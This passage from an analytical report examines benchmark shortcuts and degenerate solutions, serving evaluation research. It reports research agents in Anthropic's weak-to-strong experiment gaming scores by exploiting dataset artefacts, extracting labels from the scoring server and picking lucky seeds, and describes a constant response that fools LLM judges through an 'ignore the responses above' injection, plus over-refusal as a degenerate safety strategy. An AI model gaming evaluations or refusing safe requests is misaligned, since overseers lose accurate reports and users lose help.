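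*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, for every leading model and benchmark it tested, accuracy without the images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. This comparison doesn't account for random guessing, which scores 25% on questions with four options. A model that scored 26% without images and 50% with them would fit the description, although nearly all of its accuracy above chance would come from the images.

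Blind tests of this kind measure what a model can already do without the image, not what it could learn to do from patterns in the benchmark. To measure that, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that designers train a blind model on their own benchmark before releasing it. The method divides the test questions into five parts, trains a small language model on the text and answers of four, and tests it on the fifth, repeating the process until each part has been the test once. No model is tested on a question it trained on, so any gain comes from patterns that the questions share.

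| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning in video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |

The largest gains were on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

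On MMMU the small model learned almost nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from its earlier training. For instance, a model may be able to estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing one. Removing predictable questions can make learnable patterns less useful. When Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, the blind score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

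### What a partial-input score proves

A high partial-input score proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the whole input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They took items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. One hypothesis, that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, contradicted the original premise, which put her in a green field. The new premise put her in the Sahara.

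A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the original, flawed data but usually changed its answer. On the SNLI items, it labelled 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16% overall.

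This does not contradict the results of McCoy and colleagues, because a model that looks for shared words has to read the premise but still does not reason about what the sentences mean. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test with more tasks and datasets, and found that some models rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

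A low score does not prove that the data are clean either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by planting an artefact in SNLI. One code word is added to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the pair determines the label but neither word does so alone. For example, code word A in the premise means entailment when paired with B in the hypothesis, neutral with D, and contradiction with F. A model that sees only one sentence gains nothing from its code word, but a model that sees both can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

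They also found an artefact of this kind in the original data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. Knowing that the premise ends in "camera" doesn't help a person judge whether a boy is crying, but the word helped the model, apparently because people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

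The result also depends on how hard the tester looks for shortcuts. Before training, Brown and colleagues' blind model scored about as low on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2). After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. An evaluator who had tested only the untrained model would have judged the two benchmarks equally sound.

### From classifiers to research agents

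A classifier learns a shortcut through its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a simple rule is right on most of the training examples, learning it removes most of the error, and little error remains to push the classifier towards a better rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Nobody chooses the shortcut, and the trained classifier provides no description of the rule it follows, so researchers had to infer it from specially built tests such as HANS.

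Geirhos and colleagues regard reward hacking as shortcut learning in systems that learn by trial and error, such as an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Rogero also counts the pneumonia network as a case of reward hacking, even though it learned from labelled examples. That classification fits the broad definition of reward hacking.

A research agent can find a shortcut by analysing the data. Given labelled VSI-Bench questions, it could tabulate the answers and see within seconds that most answers to the counting questions are "2". It could also run the full procedure of Brown and colleagues, which takes about 36 minutes for this benchmark on one GPU. The agent can describe the pattern in its notes and decide whether to exploit it, report it as a flaw or leave it alone.

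An agent's trajectory, the record of its reasoning and commands, may therefore contain evidence that no classifier provides. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, however. Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence, even though they found that another model could use it to predict the chosen option more than 90% of the time.

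An agent can also exploit a shortcut without knowing it, because the models it trains are prone to shortcut learning. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates. An agent asked to improve spatial reasoning might naturally try the same thing. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. An agent that saw only the 20.4-point gain could honestly report a large improvement in visual understanding, and nothing in its trajectory would look suspicious.

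## The weak-to-strong experiment: high scores without using the weak teacher

In Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment, agents found shortcuts in two of the three datasets and used them to get high scores. The designers had tried to remove such shortcuts in advance, but one of their precautions created one of the two.

### The problem and its score

People can train today's models with feedback because they can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. That may stop working once a model writes, say, a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human. Their procedure, developed at OpenAI, has three steps:

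1. Train a small model on correct labels. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Separately, train the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best result one could expect from the student.

The student might learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better. A model that can write complicated code should already have some ability to judge whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher would only have to draw out that ability. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between teacher and ceiling on language tasks. Adding a training term that favoured confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer on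 predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the task Anthropic later gave its agents.

The share of the gap that a method closes is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (fully supervised strong model − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test, usually accuracy. As the research group EleutherAI points out, a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0.

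Suppose a teacher has an accuracy of 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.85, on a test where half the labels are positive. The gap is 0.25, so each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.04 to PGR.

| What the agent submits | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| The same label for every item | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| The teacher's own predictions | 0.60 | 0 |
| Predictions from a shortcut | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Predictions from the fully supervised model | 0.85 | 1 |

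A constant answer does worse than the teacher here, so its PGR is negative. This holds whenever the labels are balanced and the teacher is better than chance. Wen and colleagues chose a teacher that was better than chance on all their datasets.

PGR doesn't protect against shortcuts in this way, because its formula contains only three scores, and none of them depends on whether the method used the teacher's labels. A shortcut with an accuracy of 0.82 therefore gets the same PGR as a student that reached 0.82 by learning from its teacher. A shortcut with an accuracy above 0.85 would even get a PGR above 1.

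### The three testbeds

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion. Wen and colleagues picked this pair because the gap between them was large and both were small enough to train in under two hours.

They built three testbeds, each of which asks a yes-or-no question. On the chat testbed, the model judges which of two responses is better. On the mathematics and coding testbeds, it judges whether a proposed solution is right. Each testbed has separate training data for teacher and student, an ordinary held-out test and an out-of-distribution test:

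| Testbed | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition |
| Coding | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

To guard against shortcuts, the researchers balanced the coding solutions by difficulty and kept all correct labels on the scoring server. They also checked that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its original training data, and they collected the coding solutions from a variety of language models so that no single model's style would bias the data.

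The agents had to beat four earlier methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. One trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another trained it only on the labels the teacher was confident about. A third, unsupervised elicitation, relied on the student's own untrained judgements. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that helped the teacher judge better. The best of the four had a PGR of 0.23 on the chat testbed.

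### What the agents achieved on chat

Anthropic then set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on the chat testbed. Each agent had its own isolated computer and could exchange findings and code with the others through a forum. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that their final PGR was almost three times the human result.

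With the suggestions, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the teacher and ceiling accuracies from the invented example above, the human researchers' best method would be right about 66% of the time and the agents' about 84%.

The agents' result is only loosely comparable with that of the human researchers. The humans had seven days to tune existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check every idea against the test as often as they liked. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing ideas that happened to do well on the test data. But the gain is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, and the methods were mostly recognisable research.

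One of these methods had a PGR of 0.78. It first prompts the untrained student to choose the better response in each pair, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly the student favours one response. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of item, such as those where the teacher has low confidence or the student's answers vary with the prompt. Bayes' rule combines the student's preference and the teacher's label into a probability that each label is correct. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method updates them twice using the trained student's predictions.

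Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only half the training examples. It favours those whose labels fit the student's internal representation of the text, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Both methods start from the teacher's labels and use the student's knowledge to decide which to trust, which is what the task was meant to encourage.

### The most frequent answer in mathematics

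According to Anthropic, one agent skipped the teacher on the mathematics testbed after noticing that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct.

Suppose a problem has ten proposed solutions. Four give the correct answer, 12. Two give 7, and the other four give 3, 9, 15 and 30. Because 12 is the most frequent answer, the rule marks the four solutions that reach it as right and the other six as wrong. All ten labels are correct, even though the rule doesn't check the algebra in any solution.

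The rule counts answers within each problem, so it can beat a majority-class predictor, which in this example would label all ten solutions wrong and be correct on six. The most frequent answer can be correct even when most solutions are wrong, because correct solutions reach the same answer while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Balancing the labels would remove any gain from always predicting the same label but would not change this pattern.

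The rule fails when many solutions share a mistake. If five of the ten end with 7 because of the same slip, three correctly end with 12 and two end with other numbers, the rule gets only the last two labels right. But it can afford such failures. If it labels every solution correctly on 80% of problems and gets 20% of the labels right on the rest, its accuracy is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

With a teacher at 0.60 and a ceiling at 0.85, a student score of 0.84 gives a PGR of 0.96, about the same as the agents' best result on chat.

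This calculation doesn't depend on the teacher, so replacing the teacher's labels with random ones would not change the predictions. It doesn't depend on the student's ability to judge a proof either, since a short script could count the answers.

A method can leave out the weak teacher and still serve the purpose of the research. Unsupervised elicitation, one of the methods that the human researchers tuned, does not use the teacher's labels, but it still draws on what the strong model knows. Wen and colleagues object that the agents' solutions on mathematics and coding used neither the weak supervision nor the strong model's latent abilities. Majority voting is harder to classify as an exploit than most shortcuts, because researchers also use it legitimately to get better answers from a model.

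### Grouping code by its author

On the coding testbed, the agents found a way to group solutions by the language model that wrote them. Some groups contained more correct solutions than others, so a solution's group was a clue to its label.

Suppose that two models, A and B, each wrote 100 of the solutions:

| | Solutions by model A | Solutions by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 40 right, 10 wrong | 10 right, 40 wrong |
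| Medium problems | 40 right, 10 wrong | 10 right, 40 wrong |

Half of the solutions are right at each level of difficulty, as the designers intended. A constant answer therefore has an accuracy of 0.50, and so does any rule based on difficulty alone. But a rule that labels every solution from model A right and every solution from model B wrong has an accuracy of 0.80. With the same invented teacher and ceiling as before, its PGR is 0.80.

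This shortcut exists only because the researchers used solutions from several models, which they did to avoid a different bias. They could have prevented the shortcut by balancing right and wrong solutions for each model as well as for each level of difficulty, but they would first have had to suspect that it mattered which model wrote a solution.

The agents did not have the authors' names, so they had to infer the groups from the code. Language models are good at this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can detect authorship from subtle clues, so information can leak through channels a human reviewer would not check. A person reading the dataset would see ordinary programs, some of them broken.

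An agent also has to find out which groups are more often right without any correct labels. It can do this by marking one group as right, submitting the predictions to the scoring server and seeing whether the PGR goes up.

The agent again doesn't need the teacher's labels, and it doesn't need to understand what the programs do. The case closely resembles the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, except that the shortcut is who wrote the code rather than which hospital the patient was in. Grouping the solutions took more skill than counting answers, but even an agent that perfected it would have learned nothing about how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which is what the task was meant to test.

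### Why the out-of-distribution test did not expose the shortcuts

All three testbeds had an out-of-distribution test that might have exposed such shortcuts, but Wen and colleagues found that on mathematics and coding, the high-scoring ideas that exploited patterns in the data also worked on the out-of-distribution data.

This is because the tests changed the problems but not the patterns. Moving from DAPO-Math-17K to the AIME gives the model new and often harder problems, but correct solutions still agree with one another, so the most frequent answer is still a good guess. Likewise, moving from easy to hard coding problems does not hide which model wrote a solution, and a model that writes better code than another on medium problems will probably do so on hard ones too.

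An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the clue and the label, as the pictures with moved stars and moons did. A comparable test for the coding testbed would use solutions from models that wrote none of the training data, or equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the same models. For the mathematics testbed, it would use problems where a wrong answer is at least as common as the right one.

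To build such a test, a designer has to know which pattern to break. The researchers had not predicted any of the hacks before running the agents. They patched the environment as they found each hack, but the agents kept finding new ways around the task.

The chat testbed may have held up better because its out-of-distribution test used different datasets. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 were built differently from the HelpSteer data, so an accidental pattern in one dataset is less likely to recur in another. The mathematics and coding tests changed only the source or difficulty of the problems.

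The agents found other ways to raise their scores, including picking lucky random seeds, extracting labels from the scoring server and running the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

### Whether the chat result holds up elsewhere

In response to the shortcuts, Wen and colleagues had the agents do their hill-climbing on chat, the testbed that had proved hardest to hack. They kept mathematics and coding to test whether the ideas discovered on chat worked on other kinds of data. They tested two of the agents' leading methods, allowing changes to hyperparameters such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves.

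| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading method | Not listed separately | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method worked on both new testbeds. Its PGR on coding was half its PGR on chat, but still about double that of the best hand-tuned method. The other method worked on mathematics but left the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

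These results are better evidence for the best method than the 0.97. A method designed for comparing chat responses cannot contain a step that counts answers to mathematics problems, and fixing it in advance limits how far anyone could fit it to the new data. But the mathematics and coding data still contained the patterns that the agents had exploited. A student trained on the coding data could have learned on its own to recognise the authors. A dataset without known shortcuts would have been a cleaner test.

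Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had "vanished in production." Anthropic's summary also calls this method the agents' most effective.

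According to the technical account, this trial used the method that combines the student's leanings with the teacher's labels, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that reached 0.97 would work on a production model.

These methods can depend heavily on their original setting. This one needs the untrained strong model to have a clear preference between two responses, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many of the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect, plausibly but without having tested it, that they failed to draw the preferences out properly because they had the model choose between "A" and "B" in a single token without reasoning first.

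A method can depend on a quirk of one model or dataset without being a trivial strategy. The 0.78 method used the teacher's labels and the student's knowledge as the researchers had hoped, but gave no measurable benefit in the new setting. Counting answers worked on new mathematics problems without using the teacher at all. Success on new data therefore cannot show by itself whether a method addresses the intended research problem.

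Wen and colleagues recommended that agents hill-climb on several datasets from different domains, and that researchers then test the resulting ideas on entirely new ones. Anthropic later adopted much of this advice in its work on ten alignment failures. The resulting paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cites the weak-to-strong experiment as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. Li and colleagues have since included a version of the weak-to-strong task among the 13 research tasks they use to test monitors.

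## Doing nothing, refusing everything and other degenerate solutions

A null agent takes no action, or returns the same empty or fixed response to every task. This requires no work, whereas the weak-to-strong agents had to do some work to group programs by their author. A null agent scores well wherever the evaluation cannot distinguish a correct outcome from no outcome.

A degenerate solution satisfies an objective by removing what made it hard. A network whose weights never change cannot forget what it learned, and a chatbot that refuses every request never helps a criminal. Some degenerate solutions take substantial engineering work, but none solves the intended problem.

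### An airline agent that does nothing

τ-bench is a test of customer-service agents. The agent gets a company's policy, talks to a simulated customer, and uses tools to look up or change records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns immediately, without reading anything, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which copied the whole database into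 its replies, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also satisfied some of the checks for required text.

The null agent looks even better on a stricter metric. To measure reliability, τ-bench reports pass^k, the share of tasks an agent passes on all *k* attempts. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task on each attempt has a pass^1 of 70% but a pass^3 of only 34%. The null agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any *k* and beats the other agent once *k* reaches 3.

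Kang (2025), one of Zhu's co-authors, reports in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that the null agent also outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini. Four of the 13 agents on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for the original 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, score below 38%. The leaderboard warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys.

An agent can score below 38% and still be more useful than one that does nothing. An agent that correctly handles half of the forbidden requests and a quarter of the legitimate ones would score about 35%, but it would help some customers, unlike the null agent. The overall score hides this because it mixes two kinds of task. If they were scored separately, the null agent would get 100% on the requests it should decline and 0% on the rest.

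Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two ways in which a benchmark can fail:

- Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test.
- Outcome validity requires that the evaluation reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded.

SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software, violates outcome validity when a wrong patch passes an incomplete set of tests. The τ-bench flaw is harder to classify, and Zhu and colleagues put it under task validity in one part of their paper and outcome validity in another. If success means only that the airline did not pay a forbidden refund, the null agent succeeded without knowing the ticket rules, so the task is at fault and should be replaced. If success also requires telling the customer no, the null agent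 failed and the evaluation missed it, so the benchmark needs to check what the agent tells the customer.

The last item in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is whether a benchmark's developers report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this criterion, because its developers had reported how a search engine scored.

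UIUC Kang Lab has since released a patch that stops the null agent from scoring as high as 38%, according to the code repository for its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. In τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, some tasks also set goals in ordinary language, and a grading model decides whether the agent met them, according to documentation from UK Government BEIS. τ³-bench, released in March 2026, includes task fixes from the community, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's developers.

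### Constant responses to an automatic judge

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, either to choose the better of two responses or to compare a response with a correct one. Using such a judge is an improvement only if it does not reward empty answers.

In the best-known attack, from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in reply to all 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 compared each response with one from a reference model, and the text won 86.5% of the comparisons after an adjustment for length. The best verified model at the time won 57.5%.

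Zheng and colleagues first tried simple constant responses that described themselves as accurate and complete, but these won less than 1% of the time. A more successful response imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It included an instruction to ignore the responses above, followed by a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty responses. The judge treated these as the real responses, rated them equal, and chose whichever came first. The fake responses were labelled so that this choice counted as a win. This alone won 76.8% of the time, and adding a nonsense prefix found by automated search raised the win rate further. The response ignored every question, as a trivial strategy does, but it had to be designed to exploit a particular judge.

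A response that contains no answer can fool a judge that has been given the correct one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run went wrong, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge compared the model's answers with reference solutions and rewarded matches. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

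Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses to a range of judges. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted them on a dataset covering many subjects:

| Response | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Solution" | 69.6% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
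| Average of all ten | 66.2% | 51.4% | 10.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The two newest judges rarely made this mistake on this dataset, though o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time on another. The weakness also seems easy to remove with training. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them incorrect and added them to the training data for new judges. These judges almost never accepted any of the ten responses on this dataset.

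Evidence on judges from 2026 is more mixed. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of identical answers, which should be judged ties. Neither Qwen2.5-32B nor Qwen3.6-35B ever preferred either answer on 102 such pairs. But a judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test, so the researchers also tested pairs in which one answer was better. With neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 82.4% of the time. With stricter instructions, it did so only 58.8% of the time, although it still passed the test with identical answers.

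Blank answers need a separate test. In an exploratory study by the same group, a small Llama model declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of identical blank ones.

Part of a judge's score may also be independent of the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the rubric, the list of criteria a judge applies. These classifiers could partly predict the judges' scores. The judges' verdicts also often stayed the same when the researchers reversed the response or the criterion.

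Some researchers now warn the judge in its prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tells its judge to check whether a response is "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to treat it as very poor. This may help against texts like Zheng's, but it may miss a response that is only a colon, because a colon is not obviously an attack.

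Tests of judges can have trivial solutions too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, describes three mistakes in its own data. In one, the choice of prompt wordings for each item gave away the correct answer. Asking what a rule with no understanding would score exposed all three, and the paper recommends reporting that score before any model's.

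### A network that cannot forget

The null agent on τ-bench leaves a database unchanged. In machine learning research, an agent can do something similar by leaving a model unchanged.

Li and colleagues audited the scoring of tasks from two benchmarks for research agents and listed an exploit for each. One task is continual learning, in which an image classifier must learn new classes in stages without forgetting the earlier ones. Forgetting is a problem because training on new classes changes the network's weights, including those that it used to recognise the old classes. The exploit avoids this in three steps:

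1. Take a network that someone has already trained on a large collection of images, and freeze its weights.
2. For each new class, run the training images through the network and average the resulting feature vectors, the lists of numbers with which the network represents each image.
3. Give a new image the label of the class whose average is closest.

The classifier assigns image x to the class c that minimises the distance ‖f(x) − μ_c‖, where f(x) is the image's feature vector and μ_c is the average feature vector for class c. Adding a class changes neither f nor the averages of the earlier classes, so it causes no forgetting. Accuracy can still fall as classes are added, because an image may be closer to a new class's average than to its own.

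The task's metric is the accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the stages. Here is how two methods might compare on an invented task with three stages:

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Network that learns new features and forgets some old ones | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Li and colleagues report that the frozen network, which is never updated, gets the same score as InfLoRA, a published method that adds small trainable parts to a pretrained network and is designed to keep new learning from disturbing the old. In their words, the metric cannot distinguish "no forgetting because the method works" from "nothing was learned".

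The second phrase is a little harsh, because the class averages come from the training data and the classifier does recognise the new classes. The frozen network doesn't learn new features, but it hardly needs to on this benchmark because the pretrained features already separate most of the classes. Images very unlike the pretraining data would be a harder test.

Other researchers have published the same method as a fair baseline. In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) froze a pretrained network, averaged the features of each class and assigned each input to the class with the nearest average. On CIFAR-100, one of the datasets in the agents' task, this beat most of the continual-learning methods that started from the same network. They used the result to ask whether those methods needed to be so complex.

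An agent could submit the same code, but if it presents the frozen network as a new way to prevent forgetting, it gets credit for solving a problem it avoided.

Li and colleagues found several similar exploits:

- **Adapting a retrieval model to altered images and captions.** An agent can submit the original model as the "adapted" one, for instance by setting the learning rate to zero. The unchanged model already beats the published baselines.
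- **Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop.** The robot earns a bonus for every step on which it stays upright. If it stands still for a whole episode, it collects about 1,000 points without hopping.
- **Transcribing Persian and Bengali text.** The error rate is the number of character corrections needed, divided by the length of the correct text. An empty transcript needs every character added, so its error rate is exactly 1. A model that writes long stretches of wrong text can score 1.5 to 3.0, so training it to write nothing looks like progress.
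- **Predicting the next frames of a video of moving digits.** The frames are mostly black, and a blank prediction can beat a real one.

The video task shows how an ordinary error measure can favour doing nothing. If a digit covers 100 white pixels, a blank frame gets those 100 pixels wrong. A model that draws the digit slightly out of place might get 40 of them right, miss 60 and turn 60 black pixels white, making 120 errors. A sharp prediction beats the blank frame only if it overlaps the true digit by more than half, so a model that has learned what digits look like and roughly how they move can score worse than one that outputs blank frames.

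Li and colleagues found most of these exploits by reading the scoring code, but they observed the one for the video task in practice, as a saved model called "ZeroPredictor".

### Safety objectives that a useless model satisfies

Many safety tests count how often a model does something bad. Doing nothing, or always doing the opposite, brings that count to zero. A second test on cases that call for the other response exposes the strategy:

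| Measure used alone | Strategy with a perfect score | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests the model helps with | Refuse every request | Share of harmless requests it refuses |
| Share of questions on which it makes a false claim | Never answer | Share of answerable questions it answers correctly |
| Share of mistaken users it agrees with | Disagree with every user | Share of correct users it agrees with |
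| Share of unnecessary actions an agent takes | Never act | Share of necessary actions it completes |

Over-refusal tests complement tests of harmful requests by measuring how often a model refuses safe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily for safety, refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. On a test with only the unsafe prompts, the same caution would have improved its score.

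*PhantomBench* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions on which a model does anything other than abstain. This metric is reasonable for questions that a model should not answer, but it has a trivial optimum, because a model that abstains from everything would have a rate of zero. The metric therefore measures caution, and evaluators need a separate set of answerable questions to find out how often the model abstains when it should answer.

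Leaving abstentions out of the calculation lets a model raise its accuracy by declining questions it would have got wrong. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 60%. If it declines 30 of the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 70 rises to 86%, although it gets no more questions right. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items of one type and another declined none, so comparing them only on the items each had answered would have been misleading.

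*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the paired design to agents that use tools, matching each task in which the agent should act with one in which it should abstain. An agent that always acts or never acts therefore fails at least one task in every pair. The code that generates the tasks is public, but the benchmark's own tasks are private so that nobody can train an agent on superficial differences within the pairs.

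A paired measure can still miss the problem if it covers the wrong cases. ETH Zurich's SRI group studied coding agents that change code even when it is already correct. It found prompts that made agents check first and leave working code alone. The same prompts did not lower performance on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so they seemed to have no downside.

The group then tested tasks in which an earlier agent had tried and failed to fix the bug. When told to fix the issue or abstain if it was already resolved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly submitted an empty patch 70% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 94% of the time. The ordinary tasks had not exposed this behavior because they contained no earlier attempt that an agent could mistake for a finished repair.

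A sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong has two degenerate solutions. A model can do well by contradicting whatever the user believes or by refusing to change its answer. A paired test exposes both because it also includes users who are right and challenges that correct a real mistake. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that training a model only to resist bad arguments made it worse at accepting good ones, and that training it only to accept good arguments made it worse at resisting bad ones. They recommend training on both.

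Degenerate solutions matter for agents that hill-climb on alignment benchmarks. One method proposed in Anthropic's August 2026 study trained a model to stand by its answer when asked "Are you sure?". If every answer in the training data were correct, the model could satisfy the objective by never changing its mind. The study also ran capability checks, but a general test of ability might not reveal this change, because a model can become stubborn without losing any knowledge. A test that includes justified corrections would reveal whether the model still changes its answer when it is wrong.

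### Making a benchmark look hard

The same problem arises when an agent writes the test instead of taking it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for research agents and revise them over ten rounds. Other models attempted the tasks after each round, and lower scores counted as progress because a benchmark that every model passes is of little use. The agent could therefore succeed by making the tasks impossible, since a broken task or a faulty grader produces the same low score as a difficult problem.

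Li and colleagues first required the agent to supply a reference solution that scored at least 0.9 on the actual grader. This excludes tasks that nothing can pass, but because the agent also writes the task and the grader, it could ask for a number that appears only in its reference solution, and every other model would fail. A judge model therefore also reviewed each benchmark for correctness, feasibility and usefulness, among other criteria, and the agent could not build on a version that the judge had rejected. The agent and the judge were both Muse Spark 1.1, so they may have shared some blind spots.

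In practice, the unaided agent had the opposite problem and made benchmarks that were too easy. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the revisions, scored 98 out of 100 on the best benchmark the agent produced without human help. The judge's criticisms included answers left in the supporting files and bugs so well known that the models had probably memorised them. When researchers told the agent in detail what to test and which sources to use, it produced a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' objections, on which Opus 5 scored 65.9.

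## Resubmitting until noise gives a high score

When a score depends partly on luck, an agent can raise it by submitting the same method repeatedly, for example 20 times, and keeping the best result. This strategy is trivial because it doesn't improve the method.

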